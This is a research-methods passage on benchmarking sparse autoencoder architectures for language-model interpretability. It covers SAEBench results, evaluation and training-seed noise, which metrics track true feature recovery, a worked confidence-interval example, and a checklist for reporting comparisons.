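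Even if two architectures are matched exactly on L0, the comparison holds only at that L0. If L0 is too low, the architecture with better reconstruction may also have worse latents. The team therefore needs to plot each architecture's scores across a range of L0 values and use more than one kind of metric.

### SAEBench and its changing winners

SAEBench contains over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained them at one middle layer per model, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia 160M, and aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They scored the SAEs with eight tests. Four are familiar from earlier sections: loss recovered, auto-interpretation, sparse probing and absorption. The other four check what happens when researchers change latents:

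- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong property, such as gender when it should predict profession. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the latents for one class to zero, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for other classes.
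- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge.

No architecture was best on every metric at every sparsity level. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these gaps nearly vanished. Matryoshka ranked fifth on loss recovered but was best on five of the eight tests in the usual L0 range, roughly 40 to 200. Above 200, it often lost its advantage. Wide ReLU SAEs, last on loss recovered, had the best single-latent probing scores once their L0 exceeded 200.

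SCR scores fell for most designs as the number of latents grew, but generally rose for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's SCR advantage on Gemma did not appear on Pythia 160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts like professions less well.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone with a new method to train several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside comparable baselines. A steady lead at six L0 values is much better evidence than a lead at one, but it can't show how much each score would change with another seed. They are therefore only partly right that this approach shows an improvement is real and not statistical noise. Seven designs, three widths, six L0 values and two models make 252 combinations, so a collection of "over 200" SAEs can't contain several seeds for each.

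SAEBench also requires its tests to be deterministic, meaning that the same SAE always gets the same score. Fixing a test's random seed achieves this but doesn't remove the noise. The seed may determine which questions are used or which latents are described, so a different seed could produce a different score.

### How much a score moves on its own

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this noise. Chanin, who also helped build SAEBench, ran the tests five times, each with a different seed, on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation came from the tests.

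If two SAEs get one evaluation each, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the score over repeated evaluations, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. For 95% confidence, the usual multiplier is 1.96. But five evaluations give only a rough idea of $s$ (the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate), so the multiplier has to come from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

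$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\;s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
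| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and sets the strength of its classifiers' penalty by cross-validation. These changes probably explain why its noise is so low. At the other extreme, the smallest reliable difference for TPP is nearly as large as the score.

RAVEL's low noise is less reassuring because the errors in the two parts of its overall score cancel almost exactly. The score averages one part for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. Each part has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, twenty times that of the average. The errors would cancel like this if the balance between the two goals varied from one evaluation to the next.

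Most auto-interpretation noise seems to come from the random choice of 1,000 latents to describe. When Chanin used the same latents every time, the standard deviation halved to 0.002. Two SAEs with different latents can't be compared this way, but describing more latents should reduce the noise.

The thresholds in the table apply only to that one SAE. Chanin repeated the measurements on three others and reports that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two, but some in the appendix differ by much more. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation is 0.007 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on GPT-2 small. The team should therefore measure $s$ on its own SAEs.

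Averaging $S$ evaluations per SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula for this is

$$t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the multiplier for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. The paper says that this gives roughly $1.6\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.0\,s$ for five. The correct results are $2.27\,s$ and $1.46\,s$, so anyone who used the published values would accept differences that are too small. The paper also offers the three-seed threshold for an experiment with three training seeds, although $s$ there measures only the noise of the test.

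### Four designs and three training seeds

To measure training noise, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Each training step used new, randomly drawn cutoffs between levels, and the four variants differed only in the number of cutoffs, from one to four, which is the kind of small change that SAE papers often propose. All had 32,768 latents and $k = 100$, and were trained on 300 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

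Chanin scored nine checkpoints of each run on 34 metrics and split each metric's variance into three shares: between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. A metric counted as separating the variants if the between-variant share exceeded 0.20, which happened in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise.

Only seven of the 34 metrics passed. Four are basic measures (squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of live latents), and the first three measure almost the same thing. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. In single-latent sparse probing, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%.

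Even seven may be slightly generous. The simulation drew fresh noise for every checkpoint, but checkpoints of one run share a seed. If all the noise came from the seed, averages over three seeds would still vary by a third as much as single seeds do. The variants' share would then be about

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 0.25$$

with no real difference between them. RAVEL's share is 0.25.

A standard analysis of variance compares the variance between variants directly with the variance between seeds. With three seeds, the test statistic is three times the first divided by the second, and with four variants it must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The published shares give RAVEL about $3 \times 0.25/0.26 = 2.9$, so it fails. The two sae-probes metrics pass, with roughly 10 and 8. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE missed Chanin's cutoff but passes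 this test, with about 9. Most of its variance came from differences between checkpoints, which include ordinary progress during training.

On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant won under each of the three seeds, so a paper that uses only one seed can report a variant as best by luck. But these nine metrics aren't extra evidence of noise. If each seed's winner were random among the four variants, the chance of three different winners would be $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4} = 0.375$, which would be about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin makes the same point about chance.

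On each of another nine metrics, the same variant won with every seed, which would happen by chance on about two. The winner differed between metrics, though. The variant with one random cutoff always did better on squared error, and the variant with two always did better on sae-probes with five latents. Training more seeds would not resolve this difference, because the two metrics measure different things. The team has to say in advance which metric its claim is about.

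SAEBench can distinguish designs that differ a lot, but is much weaker on small refinements. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, with one seed each and 1.5 billion training tokens. The rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

### Do the tests reward better latents?

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. On TPP with 500 latents, the same architecture scored higher with all three seeds, yet in Chanin's longer runs this score fell as training went on, as if more training made an SAE worse. SCR with ten latents also fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs.

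Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, to find out which tests track SAE quality. The experiment covered 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Chanin adapted sparse probing, TPP and SCR to the artificial data, then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how well their decoder directions matched the true feature directions.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when it used 16 latents. TPP's correlation was about zero with ten latents. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower when the test removed many latents. Even with ten, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three other versions of the data, with five trained SAEs each, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These samples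 are very small, but a useful test shouldn't depend so much on how often features occur.

However, sparse probing can't separate good SAEs once they all reach its accuracy ceiling. For single features that the SAEs should have learned, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy with 16 latents, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Sparse probing also doesn't measure the quality of the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, which ruins its reconstruction, the sparse probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857. The sae-probes and auto-interpretation scores stayed the same to three decimals, whereas the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. If the team's new design mainly improves the decoder, sparse probing, sae-probes and auto-interpretation won't show the improvement.

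Two of Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench, SCR and TPP, came from tests that Chanin recommends avoiding. The SCR win is still some evidence for Matryoshka, because Karvonen and colleagues mostly removed 20 latents, and SCR's correlation with true quality was still positive at that number. The other three wins were on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, though the audit didn't cover absorption.

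In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering the true features, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. For most designs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots. The best SAEs detected single features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the artificial activations, so all the designs have room to improve.

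The ranking still depends on what the artificial data look like. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more, the plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty matched the true directions best, and they couldn't explain why. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a real language model, so a design that wins on artificial data should still be tested on real activations.

### A worked example with three seeds

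Suppose the team trains its new design and TopK with three seeds each and gets these auto-interpretation scores:

| Seed | New design | TopK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.799 | 0.803 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.010 |

The mean difference is 0.006. The three differences deviate from it by 0.006, −0.010 and 0.004, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.006^2 + 0.010^2 + 0.004^2}{2}} = 0.0087.$$

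The standard error of the mean is $0.0087/\sqrt{3} = 0.0050$. Three differences give two degrees of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 4.30. The 95% confidence interval is $0.006 \pm 0.022$, or −0.016 to 0.028.

The new design could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse. Its two wins out of three don't show that it is better, since a design with no advantage would win at least two of three half the time. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of only $\pm 0.010$, which is far too narrow for three runs.

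If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the team would need 11 seeds for the interval to exclude zero. It would need about 19 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.006. Both figures are rough because the standard deviation is estimated from only three differences, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.055.

#### When to pair by seed

The calculation treats each row of the table as a pair. Pairing makes sense if the seed affects both designs in a similar way, for example by setting the order of the data. The seed can also set the initial weights for both designs if their encoders and decoders have the same shapes, as in TopK and BatchTopK. A favorable data order or set of initial weights would then raise both scores, and its effect would cancel in the difference.

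Two runs with the same seed number aren't necessarily a matched pair. Two training scripts that draw random numbers in a different order will get different weights from seed 1, and a Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder to initialise. In such cases the pairing within each row is arbitrary, and the team should compare the two columns as independent groups. The standard error is still 0.0050, because the two designs' scores happen to be uncorrelated. But this analysis has four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier falls to 2.78 and the interval narrows to $\pm 0.014$.

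With so few runs, pairing has to remove a lot of shared noise to make up for the lost degrees of freedom. If both designs vary equally between seeds and their scores have a correlation of $r$, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With three seeds, this reduction outweighs the larger t multiplier only if $r$ exceeds about 0.58, compared with about 0.14 for ten seeds.

The team should choose the analysis before seeing the scores. Sorting both columns and pairing runs by rank would shrink the interval to $\pm 0.009$ without adding any information.

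### Evaluation noise and training noise

The differences in the table contain two kinds of noise. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one SAE. If the team trains $R$ SAEs of a design and evaluates each $E$ times, the average score has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R\,E}.$$

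More evaluations reduce only the second term. A hundred evaluations of one new SAE and one TopK SAE could firmly establish that the first scores higher, but the result would apply only to those two trained SAEs. Training another pair might reverse it.

In the example, suppose $\sigma_e$ is 0.004, as in Chanin's measurement for auto-interpretation. Each difference involves two evaluations, which contribute $2 \times 0.004^2 = 0.000032$ to its variance. The total variance is $0.0087^2 = 0.000076$, so evaluation accounts for about 42% of it. If the team evaluated all six SAEs five times and averaged the results, the interval would shrink from 0.022 to about 0.018. Unlimited evaluations could not bring it below 0.016, so narrowing it further would require more training runs.

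Repeated evaluation is still worthwhile, since it takes much less compute than training and shows where the noise comes from. If nearly all of it comes from the test, the team can use more questions or a better test. The team should also use the same evaluation seeds for both designs, because testing both on the same questions cancels part of the noise.

A paper should state what its error bars cover, because bars from five evaluations of one SAE look the same on a plot as bars from five training runs.

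### What published comparisons used

| Comparison | Layers | L0 values | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, seven designs | Gemma 2 2B layer 12, Pythia 160M layer 8 | Targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 | Too few SAEs for several seeds at every setting |
| Chanin, BatchTopK and Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | 50 and 100 | 1 |
| Chanin, four Matryoshka variants | Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | 100 | 3 |
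| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five designs | None (artificial data) | 15 to 45 | 5 |
| Choi and colleagues, seven methods | One per model, four models | Three per width | 3 |
| Song and colleagues, ReLU, TopK and others | Pythia 160M layer 8, Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | Several per design, keeping the one with the highest agreement | 3 on Pythia, 2 on Gemma |
| Braun and others, end-to-end and standard SAEs | GPT-2 small layers 2, 6 and 10 | Several sparsity coefficients | 2 |

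Only the last comparison covers more than one layer of the same model. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B appears four times, so those results are easy to compare, but they don't show whether the findings hold at early or late layers. Since agreement between seeds changes with layer, the ranking of architectures may change too. The team could run its full L0 sweep at a middle layer and test two L0 values at an early layer and a late layer.

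The studies with the most seeds tend to have the shortest training runs. A SynthSAEBench SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on an H100 GPU, so five seeds take less than two hours. Each of Chanin's SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours.

### The objection that more seeds cost too much

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that running many seeds is "often infeasibly expensive" for SAEs on language models. Chanin gives the same reason for using a single seed in the longer comparison.

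The audit's compute budget weakens this objection. Its four long runs took 48 H100-hours, so two more seeds for each would have added 96. Evaluating all the audit's checkpoints took 500 to 650 H100-hours. Running every test on every checkpoint of the new runs would also have taken many hours, but evaluating only the final checkpoint of each would have been enough to compare designs. At the speeds Chanin reports, training and evaluating the eight extra SAEs this way would have taken about 110 to 120 H100-hours.

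A team with less computing power can combine the seed test with the L0 sweep by training both designs once at each of six L0 values, using a new seed and data order for each value. If the designs were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all six comparisons is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%, so six wins are fair evidence of an advantage over the range. Five wins are not enough, because equal designs would produce a result at least that lopsided 22% of the time. The twelve runs would need 36 H100-hours if each took three hours, as Chanin's Matryoshka variants did.

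This plan can't show which L0 gives the largest advantage, or how much the scores at a single L0 vary with the seed. The new seeds are essential because the same chance effect could favor one architecture in all six comparisons if they used the same data order and related initial weights.

If even twelve runs are too many, the team can narrow the claim to "In one run per design at an L0 of 64, the new design scored 0.012 higher." That is true whatever score another seed would give, but it isn't evidence that the new design is better.

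### A checklist before submission

The evidence above comes from experiments, so it doesn't show which checks reviewers of SAE papers usually ask for. Finding out would require collecting reviews, which some conferences publish on the website OpenReview, and counting the requests for more seeds, layers, L0 values or baselines. Before the team settles on a plan, it should read its conference's checklist on error bars and reproducibility and the public reviews of the papers closest to its own.

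Every item below is therefore marked as a recommendation from the evidence.

| Check | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same layer, data order, width and number of tokens for both designs, and report the computing time | Recommendation | Any of these can produce a difference that has nothing to do with the design |
| Give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new design | Recommendation | One change to the auxiliary loss improved Matryoshka scores in SynthSAEBench |
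| Test several L0 values from 20 to 200, and compare at the measured L0 | Recommendation, also made by Karvonen and colleagues | The best design changes with L0 |
| Name the main metric before training | Recommendation | Two metrics with consistent winners favoured different Matryoshka variants |
| Prefer sae-probes to the older sparse probing, add a test that depends on the decoder, and don't rely on SCR or TPP | Recommendation, largely following Chanin | SCR and TPP can fall as SAEs improve, and probing ignores the decoder |
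| Train several seeds per design and give an interval for the difference | Recommendation | On nine of 34 metrics, each seed named a different winner |
| Repeat the evaluations and report their noise separately | Recommendation | Evaluating one SAE many times can't reveal training noise |
| Decide in advance whether to pair by seed, and say what the seed controls | Recommendation | The same six scores can give an interval of 0.022, 0.014 or 0.009 |
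| Add an early and a late layer | Recommendation | Most comparisons cover a single layer per model |
| Include an SAE with a shuffled decoder or random weights | Recommendation | Several tests give such SAEs high scores |
| If more seeds cost too much, use a new seed at each L0 or narrow the claim, and state how many hours the missing runs would take | Recommendation | Six wins at six L0 values are fair evidence, and readers can judge the cost for themselves |
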